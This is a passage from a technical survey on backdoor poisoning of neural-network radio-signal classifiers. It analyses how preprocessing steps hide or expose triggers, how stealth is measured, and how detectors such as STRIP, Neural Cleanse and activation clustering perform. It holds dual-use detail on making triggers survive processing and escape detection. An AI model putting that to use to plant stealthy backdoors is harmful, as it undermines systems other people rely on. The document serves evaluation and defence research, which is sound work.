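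Sample rates differ widely between datasets. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) converts recordings made at rates from 200 kHz to 30.72 MHz to a common 7.69 MHz, so that the model cannot use the sample rate to tell transmitters apart. This conversion would shrink an eight-sample pattern in the fastest recordings to two samples and stretch one in the slowest to about 308. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their work on pre-trained models, say this variety makes it harder to optimise one trigger for many protocols.

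### Power normalisation

Zhang and colleagues describe normalisation by the root-mean-square (RMS) value, which divides every sample by √((1/N) Σ|x(n)|²). This removes any trigger that only makes the whole signal louder or quieter.

RMS normalisation makes a strong burst affect the whole recording. Suppose a recording has 256 samples of amplitude 1 and the attacker replaces eight of them (3 per cent) with samples of amplitude 10. The RMS value rises from 1 to 2.02, so normalisation shrinks the other 248 samples to amplitude 0.49. Both the network and a detector can then use this reduced amplitude, as well as the burst itself, to recognise the trigger.

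Other scaling rules make this effect stronger. *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) divides each recording by its largest absolute value, which would shrink the rest of the signal to about a tenth. *SpectrumFM* (2025) converts the samples to amplitude and phase and scales each recording by its own minimum and maximum, so a single large amplitude can compress the others. A weak trigger spread over the whole recording hardly affects any of these scales.

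### Carrier frequency and phase correction

The transmitter and receiver generate their carriers separately, so the two never match exactly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DKDNet*, write the received signal in a form that, leaving out timing errors, becomes

x(n) = a · e^(j(φ − 2πΔf·n)) · (s ∗ h)(n) + noise

Here s is the transmitted signal, h is the effect of the path through the air, ∗ is convolution (the operation a filter performs), a is a gain, φ is a constant phase offset and Δf is the carrier frequency offset (CFO) in cycles per sample. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal model in which φ can lie anywhere between −180 and 180 degrees.

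A trigger that rotates every sample by an angle θ simply adds θ to φ. For a signal with zero mean, its normalised mean squared error is

NMSE = |e^(jθ) − 1|² = 2 − 2cos θ

At 45 degrees this is about 0.59, so the change has more than half as much energy as the signal. This is a large change, but such phases are common in received signals. If φ is equally likely to take any value and is unrelated to the rest of the recording, the rotated recordings have the same distribution as the clean ones. Neither a detector nor the network can then distinguish them, so the ASR cannot exceed the false activation rate. A rotation trigger like the one from 2019 can work only if the phases in the data are not fully random when the attacker applies it.

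A receiver can use a known preamble to estimate the phase and rotate the whole signal back, which removes a phase-rotation trigger. Without known symbols, it must rely on the shape of the constellation. *Deep-OFDM* (2025) points out that a square grid looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so its points reveal the phase only up to a multiple of 90 degrees. This kind of correction can undo a 30-degree rotation but may leave a 90-degree one in place. With random data, a modulation classifier cannot detect the remaining rotation, but it would show in a preamble, whose correct orientation is known.

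Frequency correction similarly removes a trigger made of a small frequency shift. Zhang and colleagues recommend this correction for fingerprinting because the frequency offset drifts with temperature and changes quickly after a device is switched on. A small offset affects the phase more than the spectrum. Wang and colleagues simulate an offset of 50 Hz in recordings of 128 samples at 200 kHz. This offset rotates the constellation by 11.5 degrees over one recording but shifts the spectrum by only 3 per cent of a bin.

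Correction also changes a pattern that an attacker has added to stored samples. The receiver shifts each recording's phase and frequency by a different amount, so the pattern is no longer identical across recordings. The effect is greatest for long patterns. If two corrections differ by one frequency bin of a 256-sample recording, two copies of a constant-amplitude pattern that fills the recording have zero correlation after correction. For an eight-sample pattern, the correlation magnitude is still 0.998, although its phase varies. A defender who wants to expose a fixed trigger by averaging should therefore average the stored samples before correcting them.

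### Equalisation

Equalisation removes the distortion caused by the path through the air. The receiver estimates the path's response Ĥ(k) at each frequency by comparing the received preamble with the known one, then divides the received spectrum X(k) by Ĥ(k). *SMoRFFI* (2025), a Wi-Fi fingerprinting dataset and framework, equalises after frequency correction and a Fourier transform.

If a trigger acts as a fixed filter G(k) on the whole packet, the receiver includes it in the channel estimate Ĥ(k), and dividing by Ĥ(k) cancels the trigger along with the real path. A pattern D(k) added only to the data after the preamble becomes D(k)/Ĥ(k), which is largest at the frequencies that the path has weakened most. A pattern added to the preamble corrupts the estimate, and the error spreads to every symbol that the receiver divides by it.

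Some fingerprinting systems avoid estimating the path. One method divides each column of a spectrogram by its neighbour, which cancels any factor that stays constant over time. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this "channel-independent spectrogram" with an ordinary one. A trigger burst confined to one column would appear in two of the quotients, once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Another method, from He and colleagues, divides a spectrum by a shifted copy of itself, which cancels factors that vary slowly with frequency. A trigger applied as a filter with a smooth response would largely disappear, while a tone would leave two marks.

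### A burst and a tone in the STFT

Like the DFT, the STFT is linear, so one can compute its effect on a trigger without knowing the signal. A recording of 256 samples, with a window of 64 and a hop of 32, gives seven frames, which start at samples 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Each frame has 64 frequencies, so the result has 448 cells.

A burst of eight equal values at the start of the recording falls only in the first frame. Its transform is zero at seven of the 64 frequencies, which leaves 57 nonzero cells. Later in the recording the frames overlap, so the same burst falls in two or three of them. A steady tone is present in all seven frames, but it occupies only one cell in each if its frequency matches a bin. The table assumes a window that weights all 64 samples equally.

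| Trigger | Frames touched | Nonzero cells out of 448 |
|---|---|---|
| Burst, samples 0–7 | 1 | 57 |
| Burst, samples 100–107 | 2 | 114 |
| Burst, samples 60–67 | 3 | 179 |
| Tone at a bin frequency | 7 | 7 |
| Tone halfway between bins | 7 | 448 |

With time on the horizontal axis, the burst is a vertical stripe and the first tone is a thin horizontal line. If each trigger has an energy of 8 and the noise has a power of 1 per sample, the tone has twice the average noise power in each of its seven cells. The burst at the start of the recording averages an eighth of the noise power across the first frame and equals the noise power only at its peak.

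Counting nonzero cells overstates how widely the last tone spreads, because most of those cells contain very little of its energy. The spread also depends on the window. *Calibrated RF-Fingerprinting Under Interference With Heterogeneous Transmission Protocols* (2026) uses a Hann window, which fades smoothly to zero at both ends. With this window, a tone at a bin frequency is nonzero in three cells per frame, or 21 in all, and a tone halfway between bins has 99.9 per cent of its energy in four cells per frame.

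The Hann window almost erases a burst at the start of the recording. The window is close to zero over the first eight samples, and no other frame covers them, so only 0.3 per cent of the burst's energy gets through, compared with 97 per cent at the centre of a frame. Software that pads the recording before the first frame avoids this loss, so the same trigger can have very different strengths for two users with the same window length.

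### Taking the magnitude

If X is the clean complex value of an STFT cell and X* the triggered one, the reverse triangle inequality gives

| |X*| − |X| | ≤ |X* − X|

Taking magnitudes can therefore shrink a change but never enlarge it. How much of the change remains depends on the angle between it and the original value. In a cell of magnitude 1, a change of 0.03 raises the magnitude to 1.03 if it points in the same direction as the original value, but only to 1.00045 if it is at a right angle. On average, about half of the energy remains for small changes at random angles, and all of it remains if the cell was empty.

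A constant rotation is the extreme case, since the spectrogram keeps none of it as long as the angle stays the same throughout each frame. If a 45-degree rotation begins halfway through a frame of a steady tone, the two halves no longer add up fully, and the tone's magnitude falls by about 8 per cent, or 0.7 decibels (dB).

The angle can also vary with frequency. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to speech with an all-pass filter, which ideally preserves the magnitude of the whole spectrum but delays some frequencies more than others. These delays can move energy from one STFT frame to the next. The attack exceeded 94 per cent ASR in all the paper's main tests, including those on models that take spectral features as input.

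### Taking the logarithm

Many systems express the magnitude in decibels, 20·log10|X|, so that weak and strong cells are both visible in one picture. This conversion can enlarge a change to a weak cell. A change of 0.03 to a cell of magnitude 0.01 brings the magnitude to between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on its direction, which is a rise of 6 to 12 dB. The same change moves a cell of magnitude 1 by at most about 0.26 dB.

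The logarithm therefore exposes triggers with energy in quiet cells. An eight-sample burst is vulnerable because some of its energy falls outside the signal's band, while a tone inside that band can stay hidden under the signal. A single raised cell is weak evidence of a trigger, because the level of a cell containing only Gaussian noise already varies with a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB. A detector needs a pattern across many cells, such as a stripe.

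Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm softens the effect. With a constant of 0.1, the quiet cell can rise by at most 2.1 dB instead of 12 dB, while the strong cell hardly changes. The designer may add this constant only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but it also partly determines how visible a trigger is.

The logarithm also turns multiplication into addition. Ma and colleagues use this to write the log-spectrogram of a strong signal as approximately the sum of a transmitter term, a path term and a receiver term. A trigger that acts as a fixed filter would add another term, which would be roughly the same pattern in every log-spectrogram. This consistency would make the trigger easy for a network to learn and for a defender to find by averaging.

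### Why the attacker cannot be sure of the pipeline

In the 2024 attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker poisons stored I/Q samples before the user decides how to process them. Recent systems show that the user has many options. *SpectrumFM* uses amplitude and phase. *Calibrated RF-Fingerprinting* gives its network the real part, imaginary part, magnitude and phase of the spectrum. Wang and colleagues test five representations, including the autocorrelation, which is the average product of the signal and the conjugate of a delayed copy.

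A constant phase rotation remains in the raw samples and the four-part spectrum, but disappears from a log-spectrogram. It also disappears from the autocorrelation, because the conjugate has the opposite angle and cancels it. Whether a rotation trigger works therefore depends on the processing the user later chooses. An additive burst is more reliable because most of these steps preserve some of it, but it is conspicuous. An attacker who doesn't know the pipeline thus has reason to choose stronger triggers that do not depend on phase, which are usually easier to detect.

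Some networks take both time samples and an STFT as input. *Multi-modal Joint Automatic Modulation Recognition Method Towards Low SNR Sequences* feeds each to a separate stream, so the network has a chance of learning a trigger that survives in only one. Before splitting the signal, however, the system applies wavelet thresholding, which breaks the signal into short wave-like components and suppresses the weak ones. This may remove a faint noise-like trigger, but a strong burst is likely to pass.

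### Preprocessing as a defence and its cost

The strongest figures for preprocessing as a defence come from older work on adversarial perturbations, not backdoors. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020), perturbations computed against a network that took I/Q samples cut its accuracy from 98.9 per cent to 23.6 or 20.6 per cent, depending on the method. Networks trained on frequency features kept 76.8 and 73.5 per cent accuracy on the same attacked signals. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports protection in the other direction, where a network that took time samples classified 94.3 per cent of signals correctly after an attack designed for frequency features.

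These results probably overstate the protection against backdoors. An adversarial perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one trained network, and a network with a different input has different weaknesses. A backdoored network trains on the processed trigger, so it can learn whatever remains of it. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 attack still worked on spectrograms, though often less well than on raw samples. They suggest that the STFT makes the device's features clearer and weakens the trigger.

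Preprocessing is a more reliable defence when it removes a whole family of triggers by construction, as RMS normalisation does with changes of gain. Random variation in training can have a similar effect. If the user rotates every training example by a random angle, the poisoned examples no longer have a distinctive phase that the network could learn as a trigger. This should reduce accuracy only slightly where received signals already arrive at every phase. Applying a new filter only after training is riskier because it also changes clean inputs. Xiong and colleagues note that filtering, resampling and compression can disrupt audio triggers but may also harm recognition of ordinary speech.

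The effect of a processing step on clean accuracy varies with the data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without an attack, switching a convolutional network from raw samples to spectrograms lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 87.9 per cent on ORACLE, a Wi-Fi dataset, but raised it by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points on their other four datasets. A simple fully connected network reached only about 20 per cent on raw samples from their LoRa recordings, and they suspect this was because they had downsampled the recordings from 1,024 samples to 256.

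More recent work also finds that using spectrograms need not reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that networks fed with I/Q samples always did worse than those fed with spectrograms when the wireless channel changed between training and use. However, dividing neighbouring spectrogram columns gave lower accuracy than the plain spectrogram in their comparison, perhaps because the division also weakens the hardware fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues warn that equalisation can weaken it too. The steps that remove filter-like triggers can also remove the fingerprint, since it is partly a fixed, filter-like distortion.

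For modulation classification, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated signals with noise alone, then adapted it to signals that had also arrived by several paths. Accuracy was 42.8 per cent with raw I/Q samples, 38.5 per cent with the autocorrelation and 26.0 per cent with an image of the constellation. These figures are low partly because some of the signals are extremely noisy. Replacing I/Q samples with the autocorrelation would thus lower accuracy by about four percentage points, but it would remove every constant rotation. The most accurate combination of inputs, at 47.6 per cent, was the autocorrelation with raw samples, amplitude and phase. Because this combination includes the raw samples, the network can read a rotation trigger as easily as before.

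## How trigger visibility is measured

Each processing step can expose or hide a trigger, so calling a trigger stealthy means little without specifying the detector and the stage at which that detector works. Researchers have used measures ranging from a single energy ratio to tests on the trained network. Calculated values without a named source are original to this report.

### Size of the change

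Tang and colleagues measure stealth by the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which compares a clean recording x with its triggered version x*:

NMSE = Σ|x*(n) − x(n)|² / Σ|x(n) − x̄|²

Here x̄ is the mean of the clean samples, usually close to zero. An NMSE of 0.01 means the change has 1 per cent of the signal's energy.

NMSE depends only on total energy, so it does not show whether a change is concentrated in time or frequency. The steady tone, the single pulse, the noise-like sequence and the tone burst compared earlier would all score 0.01, whether the ratio is computed from the samples or from the complex spectrum. Averaging over the whole recording also makes short triggers seem weaker than they are. Tang and colleagues alter at most 10 per cent of the samples, and their highest average NMSE is 0.091, so the change in the altered samples has at least 91 per cent of the signal's average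 power.

They take an average NMSE below 1 as a sign that the trigger falls inside the distribution of clean recordings. This is a weak standard. Replacing every sample with the mean, which in most recordings amounts to silence, gives an NMSE of exactly 1. Silencing nine tenths of a constant-amplitude signal gives 0.9, which passes. Any rotation of less than 60 degrees also passes, although Tang and colleagues criticise the 2019 rotation trigger as easy to detect. The standard can also exclude normal signals, since swapping a recording for an unrelated clean one of equal power gives an NMSE of about 2.

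Zhao and colleagues report l-norms of the trigger. The l2 norm also doesn't show how concentrated the trigger is. The l∞ norm, the largest magnitude at any point, shows concentration only in the domain where it is computed. For the pulse described earlier, it is 3.2 in the waveform and 0.1 in the spectrum, and for the tone it is the reverse.

They also report how much the trigger changes the input's l2 norm, ‖x*‖ − ‖x‖. This change can be much smaller than the norm of the difference, ‖x* − x‖. In the earlier example, the signal has a norm of 32 and the trigger a norm of 3.2. If the two are uncorrelated, adding the trigger raises the input's norm by only 0.16. Rotating the signal by any angle leaves its norm unchanged.

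Zhao and colleagues repeat this measurement after the STFT, but the second figure may add little. If the overlapping windows give every sample the same total weight, the l2 norm of the magnitude spectrogram is a fixed multiple of the recording's norm. The two may not be proportional if the windows weight samples unequally, as often happens at the ends of a recording, or if the spectrogram is logarithmic.

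A more informative measure of size would be the largest ratio of the change's power to the normal power in any single sample, frequency bin or spectrogram cell. Computing it still requires both the clean and the triggered version of a recording, which a researcher has but a defender normally does not.

### Plots

A waveform plot shows bursts, a constellation plot shows samples far from their expected points, and a spectrogram shows stripes and lines, but each leaves something out. The spectrogram discards phase. The constellation plot discards the order of samples, so a weak steady tone only blurs each point slightly.

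The scale of a plot can affect how visible a trigger looks. A linear colour scale, for example, can hide a change that a decibel scale would show. In Zhao and colleagues' waveform plots, the large patch trigger stretches the vertical axis. Zhao and colleagues also amplify the triggers tenfold in their time-frequency plots to make them visible.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) compares the constellations of a clean and a poisoned BPSK recording, which look alike. This plot is evidence about the training set, not about the inputs that activate the backdoor, because the poisoned training example does not contain the trigger. The attacker perturbs a BPSK recording until the network's internal features resemble those of a triggered 8PSK recording (8PSK uses eight phases). The trigger sent later is a separate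 random pattern, 40 samples long in the plotted example.

Zhao and colleagues themselves consider visual inspection insufficient. A researcher could turn it into a measurement by showing people a shuffled mix of clean and triggered plots, then counting how many triggers they find and how many clean plots they wrongly flag.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest looks for unusual inputs without using the network. It builds many random trees. At each branch, the algorithm picks one feature at random, such as the I value of sample 40, and splits the data at a random value of that feature. It continues until each input stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. According to Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, anomalies are "few and different", which makes them easy to isolate. The usual score is

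s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the input and c is the average expected for a dataset of that size. A score near 1 marks an anomaly.

Isolation forest is better suited to a lone input with extreme values than to a poisoned training set, where hundreds of examples may share one trigger. A single split may separate the whole group from the clean data, but isolating one member takes many more splits. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to find poisoned examples because they resemble each other, but the method is based on nearly the opposite premise. The encyclopedia article *Isolation forest* mentions a 2010 extension, SCiForest, for anomalies that form clusters.

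The choice of domain affects the result independently of power. With common settings, a path through a tree makes at most about eight splits. A recording of 256 complex samples has 512 values, and an eight-sample burst changes 16 of them, so a path of eight random splits has about a 22 per cent chance of using any changed value. In the 448-cell spectrogram described earlier, the same burst can change between 57 and 179 cells, raising the chance to 66–98 per cent. Many of those changes are tiny, but the forest has more opportunities to use them. A faint trigger spread over every value creates the opposite problem for the defender, because every split uses a changed value but no single value looks unusual.

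### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the isolation forest also flagged 16 per cent of the clean ORACLE recordings in the time domain. It flagged 44 per cent of the clean LoRa recordings in the time domain and 28 per cent in the time-frequency domain.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 10 per cent contain a trigger. A detector flags 20 per cent of the poisoned examples and 16 per cent of the clean ones:

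| | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clean | 9,000 | 1,440 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,640 |

Only 200 of the 1,640 flagged examples, or about 12 per cent, contain the trigger. Picking examples at random would give 10 per cent. If the detector had still flagged those 200 examples but only 1 per cent of the clean ones, it would have raised 90 false alarms, and about 69 per cent of the flagged examples would have contained the trigger.

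In general, if p is the share of poisoned examples, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Triggers may be much rarer among the inputs a deployed system receives. If one input in a thousand has a trigger, about one in 800 alarms from the detector in the example is correct.

The false alarm rate F also depends on the defender's threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both F and the detection rate D, so the detection rates of two triggers are comparable only at the same false alarm rate.

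### Higher-order statistics

Higher-order statistics describe how samples are distributed beyond their average power. One of them, a fourth-order cumulant, is defined for a zero-mean signal as

C₄₂ = E|x|⁴ − |E[x²]|² − 2(E|x|²)²

where E is an average over the samples. At unit power and without noise, its value is −2 for BPSK and −1 for 8PSK. For Gaussian noise it is 0. Rotating the constellation does not change it.

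Huang and colleagues argue that such statistics easily expose the rotation trigger. For example, if an attacker rotates an 8PSK recording and relabels it as BPSK, its cumulant stays at −1, which contradicts the label. They base this argument on earlier work on modulation classification and report no test of their own. The check detects only the false label, so it fails if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged.

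Huang and colleagues conclude that the statistics would not reveal their own attack, in which the poisoned examples look like BPSK and have BPSK labels. This conclusion applies only to the training set. After deployment, a defender could compare the cumulant of an incoming signal with the class that the network outputs. A triggered 8PSK signal that the network classifies as BPSK might show a mismatch, unless the trigger distorts the cumulant too much. This comparison is of little use for RF fingerprinting, because many devices share the same modulation.

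### Classifiers trained on spectra

A defender can also train a second network to distinguish the spectra of clean and triggered inputs, as researchers have done with images. Zhao, Tang, Huang and their colleagues did not include such a detector in their evaluations.

A trained detector's score depends on the triggers used to train it. Like a matched filter, a detector trained on the trigger under test estimates how visible that trigger is to a well-informed defender. If the detector is trained on other triggers of the same type, its score shows whether knowing the attack type is enough to detect the trigger. An isolation forest needs no examples of triggers, so it could miss a trigger that a trained classifier catches without the two results contradicting each other. Even a trained classifier can't detect changes that its input doesn't capture, such as a constant phase rotation when the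 input contains only magnitudes.

### Detectors that use the model

STRIP tests whether the network keeps giving the same answer when its input changes drastically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, mix each incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and pass the mixtures to the network. They then average the entropy of its predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y(n, i) · log₂ y(n, i)

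Here y(n, i) is the probability that the network assigns to class i for mixture n. A clean input tends to produce varied or uncertain predictions across mixtures, so the entropy is high. If a trigger survives the mixing, the network keeps predicting the target class and the entropy is low.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs and choose the point below which, say, 1 per cent of them should fall. This method can give an unusable threshold when the target false alarm rate is very low. For their handwritten digits, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so a target of 0.05 per cent gives a negative threshold, and entropy is never negative. They also acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on inputs from certain classes.

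When STRIP mixes radio signals, it adds a second transmission about as strong as the first, so it can miss a trigger that works well alone but not under heavy interference. Researchers also need to state where in the processing they mix the signals, because averaging two logarithmic spectrograms does not give the spectrogram of the two recordings added together.

Zhao and colleagues report STRIP results as the difference in entropy between poisoned and benign inputs, and treat a negative value as a possible detection. One of these values is only −0.0030. Without the spread of the entropies or an error rate, a reader cannot tell whether a gap that small would let a defender distinguish poisoned inputs from benign ones. Tang and colleagues instead judge by how similar two plotted entropy distributions are, which shows the spread but gives no error rate.

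Neural Cleanse examines the network without needing a triggered input. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign inputs from all other classes to it. The patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that sets where and how strongly the pattern replaces the input:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

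If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender treats that class as the likely target. The anomaly index measures how many typical deviations a patch size lies from the median. Tang and colleagues use the usual threshold of 2.

The method relies on the trigger being small and on most classes having no backdoor. Gao and colleagues cite reports that large triggers evade it. For a signal classifier, whether a trigger is small depends on the network's input. The steady tone in the earlier STFT example is small in the spectrogram but not in the waveform, and the eight-sample burst is the reverse. The method could therefore detect a trigger in one network and miss the same trigger in another.

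The threshold also needs a stated false alarm rate. If patch sizes for honest classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, and a clean model with 24 classes would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Measuring the real rate requires running the method on many clean models.

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in a training set. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record the values in its last hidden layer for every example. They then reduce these values to fewer dimensions and divide each class into two clusters. The idea is that the network assigns clean and poisoned examples to the target class for different reasons, so these values differ between them.

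The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes in their data split roughly in half, while a small cluster suggests poison.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other. A high average means that the clusters are well separated. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
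- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without one cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. If it mostly assigns them to some other class, they are probably poisoned.

The retraining test relies on false labels, so it would not expose clean-label poison that looks like its own class. The size test also has limits, because a 40 to 60 split is hard to tell from an even one. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 100 of the 250 examples in the target class were poisoned, so their result depends on how well the clusters separate.

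The separation between clean and poisoned examples in a network's features can also mislead. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may leave the two poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets with triggered images. Those triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained networks, so the result may not hold for poisoned ones. In radio data, a class that mixes faint and strong recordings may also split by noise level.

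### One input or a whole training set

Tang and colleagues distinguish stealth during training, when a detector can check recordings and labels, from stealth in use, when it has only incoming recordings. A trigger can be well hidden in one setting and easy to detect in the other. Poisoned examples with false labels may be easy to find in a training set, where the defender can also average over many recordings, even if a single triggered input is hard to detect.

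| Instrument | What it examines | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| NMSE and l-norm of the change | A pair of recordings | The clean original and the triggered version |
| Isolation forest | Inputs compared with a larger set | A set of recordings, ideally clean |
| Higher-order statistics | One recording | A label or the network's output |
| Classifier trained on spectra | One recording | Examples of triggers |
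| STRIP | One input and the model | Clean inputs for mixing |
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Correctly labelled clean inputs |
| Activation clustering | A training set | A network trained on that set |

A result in one row does not imply a similar result in another. For example, a backdoored model can pass Neural Cleanse even if an engineer would see its trigger in a spectrogram.

### Measures used by radio engineers

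Radio engineers already have ways of checking whether a transmission is in order. Error vector magnitude (EVM) measures how far the received symbols r(n) lie from the ideal constellation points s(n):

EVM = √(Σ|r(n) − s(n)|² / Σ|s(n)|²)

Unlike NMSE, error vector magnitude (EVM) does not require the clean recording, because the receiver can usually work out the ideal constellation points from the signal. Noise with a thousandth of the signal's power gives an EVM of about 3.2 per cent. A trigger with an NMSE of 0.01 would raise this to about 10.5 per cent if it reached the symbols unchanged. EVM is still an average, so a short burst may not show up unless the largest error is reported separately. EVM does not apply to analogue schemes such as FM, which have no constellation.

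A spectral mask limits the power a transmitter may emit at each frequency, most strictly outside the assigned band. Checking a signal against the mask would catch a trigger that spills too much power into neighbouring channels. But a transmitter that normally stays well below the limit could double its power in a quiet band and still comply, though a detector that compares the signal with its usual level might catch the increase.

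Bit error rate is the share of data bits that the receiver decodes incorrectly. It shows whether a trigger disrupts communication, but a low rate is poor evidence of stealth. A BPSK receiver only has to decide which of two opposite points was sent, so a change with a tenth of the signal's amplitude causes no errors when there is little noise.

The three signal studies compared here (Zhao et al., Tang et al. and Huang et al.) report none of these measures. A transmitter's spectral mask is irrelevant to a trigger written into stored data or inserted by malware in the receiver. EVM would still be relevant, because many receivers can compute it during normal operation.

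### What makes two triggers comparable

A fair comparison starts with the same data, noise levels, network and poisoning rate. It should also compare triggers at similar attack success rates, since a trigger that seldom works can afford to be fainter. For each trigger, an evaluation in both domains then needs to report:

- the energy of the change relative to the signal and to the noise, and its highest power relative to the normal level in any sample, frequency bin and spectrogram cell;
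- the window, its length and step, the scaling, and any constant added before the logarithm;
- the detection rate in the waveform and in the spectrogram, at the same false alarm rate, with thresholds set on separate clean data;
- what the detector had to work with: no triggers, other triggers of the same type, or the trigger under test;
- separate results for single inputs and for whole training sets, with the same tests run on clean data and on clean models.

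The number of clean inputs also affects how precisely the false alarm rate can be measured. At a rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 clean inputs produce about ten false alarms, and chance alone moves that count by about three in either direction.

Averaging the detection rates from the two domains can obscure a high rate in one of them. Suppose that, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, one trigger is detected 2 per cent of the time in the waveform and 50 per cent in the spectrogram, while another is detected 30 per cent of the time in each. The first has the lower average, but a defender who checks the spectrogram catches it half the time. Because a defender can check both domains, the evaluation should also report how often at least one of the two detectors raises an alarm. Setting each detector to a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent keeps the combined false alarm rate at or below 1 per cent.

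## Experiments on models that read raw I/Q samples

Earlier experiments on radio backdoors meet few of these conditions. In studies from 2019 to 2024, three groups trained networks on raw I/Q samples and judged their triggers by the waveform or by the network's behaviour. A 2025 study of an attack on pre-trained models also includes networks that take spectrograms as input. As before, calculated values without a named source are this report's own.

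### The phase-rotation trigger

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tested their 2019 attack on two of the eleven schemes in the public dataset, 8PSK and 16QAM (sixteen points in a square grid). They rotated some 16QAM recordings by a fixed angle, relabelled them as 8PSK and trained a convolutional network on the resulting data. They considered a wide range of angles and found that a small one was enough, but they do not state which angle produced the published curves.

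With 100 poisoned recordings, reported as 10 per cent of the data, the attack success rate exceeded 90 per cent at every noise level. With 400, clean accuracy stayed close to that of a network trained without poisoned data.

For the noisiest recordings, these figures are weak evidence that the network learned the trigger. Relabelling leaves the training set with more 8PSK labels than 16QAM labels. When noise hides the difference between the schemes, a network makes the fewest training errors by always predicting 8PSK. It would then have an ASR of 100 per cent without responding to the trigger, and a clean accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as a network trained without poisoned data that guesses.

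The rotation could not have contributed much there if the angle was small. When the noise has a hundred times the signal's power, the signal in 128 samples has an energy of 1.28 in units of the noise power. Rotating it by 30 degrees produces a change with an energy of 0.34. By the limit derived earlier, this can raise the ASR by at most 32 percentage points above the false activation rate.

The explanation fails at low noise, because a network that always output 8PSK would misclassify every clean 16QAM signal. A second group, Salmi and Bogucka, reproduced the attack in simulation in 2026, using eleven modulation schemes and a signal 8 dB stronger than the noise. The rotation trigger reached an ASR of about 95 per cent once they had poisoned 12 per cent of the data.

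Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried three defences. The first was to rotate the training recordings by random angles, which lowered clean accuracy from 80 to 52 per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. When they also rotated the incoming signals, accuracy fell to 37 per cent. They rejected the defence because of this loss of accuracy, and gave no figure for how well the backdoor survived it.

Rotating a signal's phase doesn't change its modulation scheme, so the loss of accuracy is surprisingly large. The network may have relied on regularities in the dataset's phases, which would also have made a rotation easy to learn. The 37 per cent accuracy is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two schemes, so this test probably used more than two classes.

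The other two defences look for unusual values in the network's last hidden layer. One measures how far each value lies from the median, relative to the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). It separated clean from poisoned examples when the attacker had poisoned 480 recordings per label, but not when the attacker had poisoned 48. The other uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping similar examples close together. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between groups, then separated clean from poisoned points with more than 98 per cent accuracy when the attacker had poisoned 80 recordings.

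That second result is less useful to a defender because training the support vector machine requires already knowing which examples contain the trigger. Overall accuracy can also be misleading when few examples are poisoned. If 80 of 1,600 examples contained the trigger, a detector that labelled every example clean would be 95 per cent accurate. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

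Later researchers objected that the trigger is easy to detect. In 2023, Zhao, Tang and colleagues argued in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* that rotated samples differ so much from normal ones in the I/Q plane that existing outlier detectors would remove them. (A different Zhao led the fingerprinting attacks of 2024 and 2025.) Tang and colleagues repeated the argument in the 2024 journal version. They cite three anomaly detectors for radio signals but do not run any of them on rotated recordings.

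Whether the objection holds depends on the phase reference. Rotation leaves the amplitude of every sample unchanged, so a detector that looks for unusually large values will miss it. The peak-to-average power ratio, which other researchers had used to detect adversarial perturbations, is also unchanged. A detector that uses the constellation's expected orientation can find the rotation, unless the clean recordings arrive at random angles, which would also stop the network from learning the trigger. As shown earlier, the rotation disappears in a spectrogram, so none of these results apply to a network that takes spectrograms as input.

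### Poison that keeps its labels

The 2019 attack uses false labels, which can reveal the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues designed their 2023 attack to avoid this by poisoning BPSK signals that keep their correct BPSK labels. The attacker's aim is to make the network classify triggered 8PSK signals as BPSK.

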